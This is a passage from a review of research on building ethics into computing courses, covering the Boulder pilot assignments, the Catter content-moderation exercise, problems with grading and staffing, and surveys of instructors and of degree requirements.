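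Ethics played a very small part in the projects, especially in software engineering courses. Many students hadn't thought about it before the focus group, and those who had considered their software's effects often thought only of the good ones. Their main reason was that the projects weren't real. Only the team, the professor and perhaps a few classmates would use the software, so the students didn't see who it could harm.

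Some participants also thought that ethics was someone else's job. "The ethical implications, that's probably another department of the company, right?" one of them asked. Another assigned the responsibility to designers. Others doubted that an engineer in a large company could get a product changed even after raising a concern. Their doubt is more reasonable than one 2020 survey respondent's view that programmers who follow instructions have no responsibility, because an engineer may accept responsibility for a product and still be overruled.

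Several students wanted clearer guidance. One, who complained that an instructor had treated ethics as entirely subjective, argued that there must be some definite dos and don'ts. The INFO-B students, by contrast, had listed the lack of right answers among the things they learned. Tran and Fiesler recommend teaching both explicit rules and ways of thinking through cases that the rules don't settle.

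The project teams' main excuse for ignoring ethics was that their work didn't feel real. This complicates the finding by Jarzemsky and colleagues that an ethical problem could help students connect an assignment to the real world. Tran and Fiesler think that both can be true. The instructions for the Boulder homework described people the program might affect, such as an applicant without a home computer. The project teams would have had to imagine such people for themselves, and most had not been asked to.

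## What stops instructors from using such assignments, and what helps?

The Boulder team replaced existing homework with ethics-based assignments so that instructors would have little extra work. The pilot still had problems with grading and staffing, and some students found the programming hard.

### When the code is hard enough already

Students who struggled with the programming paid less attention to the ethics. Fiesler and colleagues call this the most significant barrier to engagement they noticed, and think these students focused on the part that counted toward their grade. The problem seemed worst in INFO-A, which had many non-technical majors. These majors also put less imagination into their work, perhaps because they worried about getting the right answer.

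This was the instructors' impression, which they didn't measure, but it is plausible. CS-B and INFO-A used the same two assignments and the same kind of guest lecture, so the format can't easily explain the difference. If the instructors are right, the approach was weakest with students from outside computing, and reaching those students was one of its aims.

Fiesler and colleagues advise instructors to check that the ethical context doesn't make an assignment harder, and to start with exercises that students don't usually struggle with. For harder topics, they suggest introducing the dilemma in a lecture or discussion before students have to worry about the code, whereas the guest lectures in the pilot came after the assignments. A class could first debate whether a college should hold a 0 for "demonstrated interest" against an applicant, so that students who then get stuck reading the data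 file have at least thought about the question. The team also recommends letting students go over their solutions together, so that they can discuss their choices while reviewing the technical material.

The first-year course in *Starting with DEI and Ethics* avoids the problem because it includes no programming. It is a required discussion course that students take alongside their introductory programming course, so they don't have to debug a loop and think about fairness in the same exercise. But it also lacks the main advantage of the Boulder assignments, which is that the ethical question comes up in the code itself.

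### Adapting, grading and staffing

An assignment written for one Boulder course did not always work in another because the learning goals and formatting differed. The mismatch was worse if the second course covered less material. Fiesler and colleagues concluded that instructors should lead the adaptation, with help from ethics experts if necessary, or give the job to teaching assistants. This returns some of the work to the people the team had wanted to spare. Replacing one assignment at a time keeps the work manageable.

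Auto-grading was another difficulty, because automatic tests leave little room for unusual solutions and can't assess ethical reasoning. The three large courses therefore included the ethical material without grading it. Fiesler and colleagues think students might have taken it more seriously if it had been "on the test."

They suggest several ways to grade it. In interview grading, students explain their work to a grader in person. Students could also evaluate each other, or write short answers about their design choices, which staff could mark pass/fail if the class is large. At ten minutes each, interviews with all 700 students in CS-B would take nearly 120 hours per assignment. Grading short answers at a minute each would take about 12 hours, but would mostly show whether a student made an effort.

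Other teachers have the same difficulty. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 publications on the subject, and many of their authors found it particularly hard to measure what students knew. Grading may also do little to make students think about ethics. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a review by Aadarsh Padiyath, who found that students who see no value in an ethics exercise tend to satisfy the rubric and ignore the underlying questions.

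Large courses can grade writing if they have enough staff. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year computer systems course at the University of Auckland in which students write two ethics essays of 400 to 500 words, worth 8% of the grade. In 2026, nine teaching assistants marked the essays of about 425 students.

Those students also had AI tools that could write for them. When instructors made AI use optional in 2024 and 2025, roughly two thirds of students used it. In 2026, students first had to write a draft in their own words, with at least two stakeholders and a counterargument. They could then ask an AI tool to refine the draft, and had to submit a reflection and a disclosure form. More than 90% used AI under these rules. Markers judged that about four in five submissions showed critical engagement with the tool's suggestions.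 However, nobody tested whether different markers would have agreed, and there was no comparison group. In both years with grade data, AI use made no significant difference to the second essay's score once the researchers controlled for the first essay's score. The essays were separate from the technical content, but a required first draft would also suit a written reflection on code.

The last practical problem was that the pilot relied largely on guest experts to lead the discussions, which Fiesler and colleagues say is not necessarily sustainable. One alternative is a teaching assistant who works only on the ethics content, by speaking in class, training the other assistants, grading short answers and adjusting assignments. This requires funding and is similar to Harvard's use of philosophers in Embedded EthiCS. Another option is to train all the teaching assistants, who might also learn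 something. An instructor without such help can borrow published assignments or base a new one on a technology scandal in the news.

### Moderating a social network for cats

Jarzemsky and colleagues applied some of these lessons in a new assignment on content moderation, the removal of unwanted posts from a platform. They invented Catter, a social network built by and for cats, so that beginners would not have to write code that dealt directly with hate speech. In the assignment's story, dogs have been spamming Catter, and the cats, who are bad at programming, want all mentions of dogs removed.

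Students first write a program that detects the word "dog," removes every post containing it, and saves the remaining posts to a new file. The dogs then start using slang such as "doggos" and "dawg," so students extend the program to read a list of banned words from a file. Finally, the dogs post nasty comments about cats. Students use a ready-made sentiment analyzer, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative, to remove any post that contains "cat" and has a negative score.

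The invented posts below show what each step would probably do, if the program matches whole words.

| Invented post | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog next door is asleep | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| doggos rule | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| my cat is sick and miserable | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| your cat is so healthy it will never need a vet | Kept | Kept | Kept |

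The third post is a false positive, a harmless message that the program removes. The fourth is a false negative, because the program lets it through even though it could hurt a cat whose owner believed it. Even the first step involves a choice, since a program that searches for the letters "dog" anywhere in a post would catch "doggos" at once but would also delete a post about dogma.

After writing the code, students complete a written reflection. They watch a short talk by the researcher Maarten Sap on how keyword matching can miss sexist and racist speech, then critique how their own program moderates content and find a news article on a related topic.

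Jarzemsky and colleagues showed the assignment to 16 students in five focus groups. To avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about ethics, they advertised the study only as an evaluation of computer science curriculum. All the students had taken an introductory programming course. They reviewed the assignment and planned how they would solve it, but did not have to write the program. Five were graduate students and only three were freshmen, so their opinion that it suited beginners should be treated with some caution. Even they expected beginners to have trouble with the sentiment analyzer and with regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Jarzemsky and colleagues had made the assignment too technically difficult, a problem the pilot team had warned about.

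Fourteen of the 16 participants thought the video and reflection belonged in a computer science class. The cat scenario also prompted participants to think about ethics before they saw the reflection questions. They compared Catter to echo chambers on real platforms and discussed who gets to decide what to remove. One began to question the ready-made functions used in other courses, which students usually trust without knowing how they work.

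Some participants objected to the writing. One said a paper in a technical class "is not what I signed up for." Some would have preferred a standalone ethics course, and others expected the reflection to be a "grade bump," an easy way to earn marks. A few worried that instructors would impose their values, or that students would go along with the majority.

Another problem the researchers noticed was that participants talked a lot about platforms removing too much and rarely about harmful posts that get through. Many even thought real moderation was so flawed that it would be better to have none. The scenario encouraged this view, since most of what the cats wanted to remove was harmless. Jarzemsky and colleagues also suggest that participants, most of whom were white, may never have been targets of the abuse that moderators miss.

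They proposed adding posts that deserve removal, such as one participant's suggestion of false information that keeps cats away from the vet. They also broke the instructions into steps, explained the sentiment analyzer more fully and dropped a confusing reflection question. They added optional extensions, including an exercise in which students try to get posts past each other's moderators and then fix the weaknesses. This exercise might do the most to address the neglected problem of false negatives, because a student produces one by getting an insult past a partner's filter.

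On values, they recommend open-ended questions. After a trial session, they stopped asking participants whether the moderation system was harmful and asked about its implications instead. To address the dislike of writing, they suggest replacing the reflection with a class discussion, which would also reduce the staff's grading. But a discussion wouldn't help students who hesitate to disagree with the majority, and it would leave no record of what each student thought. A short private answer beforehand would help with both problems.

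Working in groups, participants also came up with their own assignments in half an hour or less. One assignment was to write a program that matches organ donors with recipients, much like the transplant exercise that had annoyed the letter writers in the 1990s.

### What instructors say

Jessie Smith, one of the pilot's co-authors, later led a survey of 138 people who taught computing in higher education, over 90% of them in the United States (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*). Almost all (93%) agreed that students gain value from discussing ethics in computing classes. But 68% said that including it takes substantial instructor time, and 51% thought that some computing topics have no ethical side.

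The recruitment text mentioned ethics, so instructors with no interest in it probably ignored the invitation, and the 93% may be too high for computing instructors in general. The obstacles are more informative, because even instructors willing to answer a survey about ethics reported them.

Each instructor answered questions about one course, and 42 had left ethics out of theirs. Some wanted to leave the subject to philosophers or other courses, put technical material first, or thought ethics would distract students. Others had no control over the curriculum, or lacked time and encouragement. Some saw no connection between ethics and their course. "It's a math class about computing," one of them wrote. Another instructor cared about ethics and suspected that an algorithms course must raise ethical issues, but hadn't thought of any.

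One of Dougherty's suggestions for the most mathematical courses uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can reliably decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given interesting behavior. An instructor could prove the theorem and then spend 10 or 15 minutes asking which commercial products promise something similar. The instructor only has to pose the question, which also helps those who feel unqualified to lecture on ethics. Dougherty argues for the idea but has not tested it. Still, it shows that instructors can believe their material has no ethical side because nobody has yet offered them a good example.

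Lack of confidence did not seem to be a major obstacle in Smith and colleagues' survey, where 67% felt confident about including ethics. That doesn't mean they would teach it well, and one respondent worried that colleagues would teach it poorly. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 61 European universities, about a third of which taught no computer ethics. Of those, 73% cited lack of time and half cited lack of expertise. Computing instructors may not have to teach ethics alone, though. In *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 318 US educators, most of whom wanted a multidisciplinary team to teach ethics both as its own course and within other courses.

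Smith and colleagues also asked the instructors who included ethics what had helped them most. Just over half chose online resources, and about a third chose collaboration with people at their own institution. The only significant difference between instructors who included ethics and those who didn't was that the first group more often had a professional community to discuss it with. The association was moderate (Cramér's V = 0.376, on a scale from 0 to 1). Smith and colleagues recommend building such communities, which is sensible and inexpensive, but the association doesn't show that they lead instructors to include ethics. Instructors who already teach ethics may look for people to discuss it with, and a department that values ethics may encourage both teaching and discussing it.

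### Adoption since the pilot

Instructors who want ready-made exercises can now choose from several collections. One of the earliest is *Ethical Reflection Modules for CS 1* by Evan Peck, who wrote the hiring exercise. Its coding exercises fit the usual topics of a first course, and its license allows noncommercial reuse. In one exercise, students write a program that collects and checks the personal details of people visiting a university. They have to consider whom their checks might exclude, such as people with hyphenated surnames if the form rejects hyphens. In another, they program a disaster-relief robot to decide whom to save first. In fall 2019, while the Boulder pilot was starting, Bucknell ran a redesigned first course with an ethical component in every core technical topic.

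Doore and colleagues also planned to publish the materials from their 2020 conference session, and hoped that teachers could use them with little or no modification. The Boulder team's experience suggests this was optimistic. Instructors who adapt a shared assignment may also leave out the ethics, as BYU's later version of the admissions exercise shows.

Official guidance has moved in the same direction. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, the guidelines of the main professional societies in computing and AI, has a knowledge area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. According to Weichert and colleagues, the guidelines recommend combining standalone courses, ethics within technical courses, and final-year projects.

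Dougherty cites two recent figures for how common ethics teaching is in computer science, 33% and 55%, which measure different things. The lower figure comes from Weichert and colleagues, who examined the requirements of 250 computer science degrees in 33 countries, mostly at highly ranked or research-intensive universities. A third required a standalone course on computing ethics, and nearly half offered none. In the United States, 45% of public universities and 26% of private ones required such a course, compared with 24% of universities elsewhere. The researchers excluded ethics taught within technical courses, so a department that used Boulder-style assignments in every programming class but had no separate ethics course would count as offering nothing.

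The 55% figure comes from *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026), which used a random sample of 100 bachelor's programs at US public and nonprofit institutions, including small colleges. The study counted any required ethics instruction, whether standalone or integrated. With 100 programs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The gap between the two counts isn't evidence of growth, because both the definition and the set of universities changed.

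*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, reports still higher figures. It checked degree requirements at the universities where most of its respondents studied. Of these, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the rest had mandatory ethics modules. The sample consists of universities whose students answered a survey, so the result is weak evidence about universities in general.

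These counts cover whole degrees, and students may meet a requirement years after their first programming course. Some teachers have put ethics assignments into the courses in between. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (2025) describes assignments in three courses from the second year to the fourth, beginning with software design and data structures. But this is still uncommon, even in AI courses, where the connection to ethics is most obvious. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) found that only 83 of 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities, or about 9%, included AI ethics. Some instructors may discuss the subject without listing it, but students choosing a course from its syllabus would not know.
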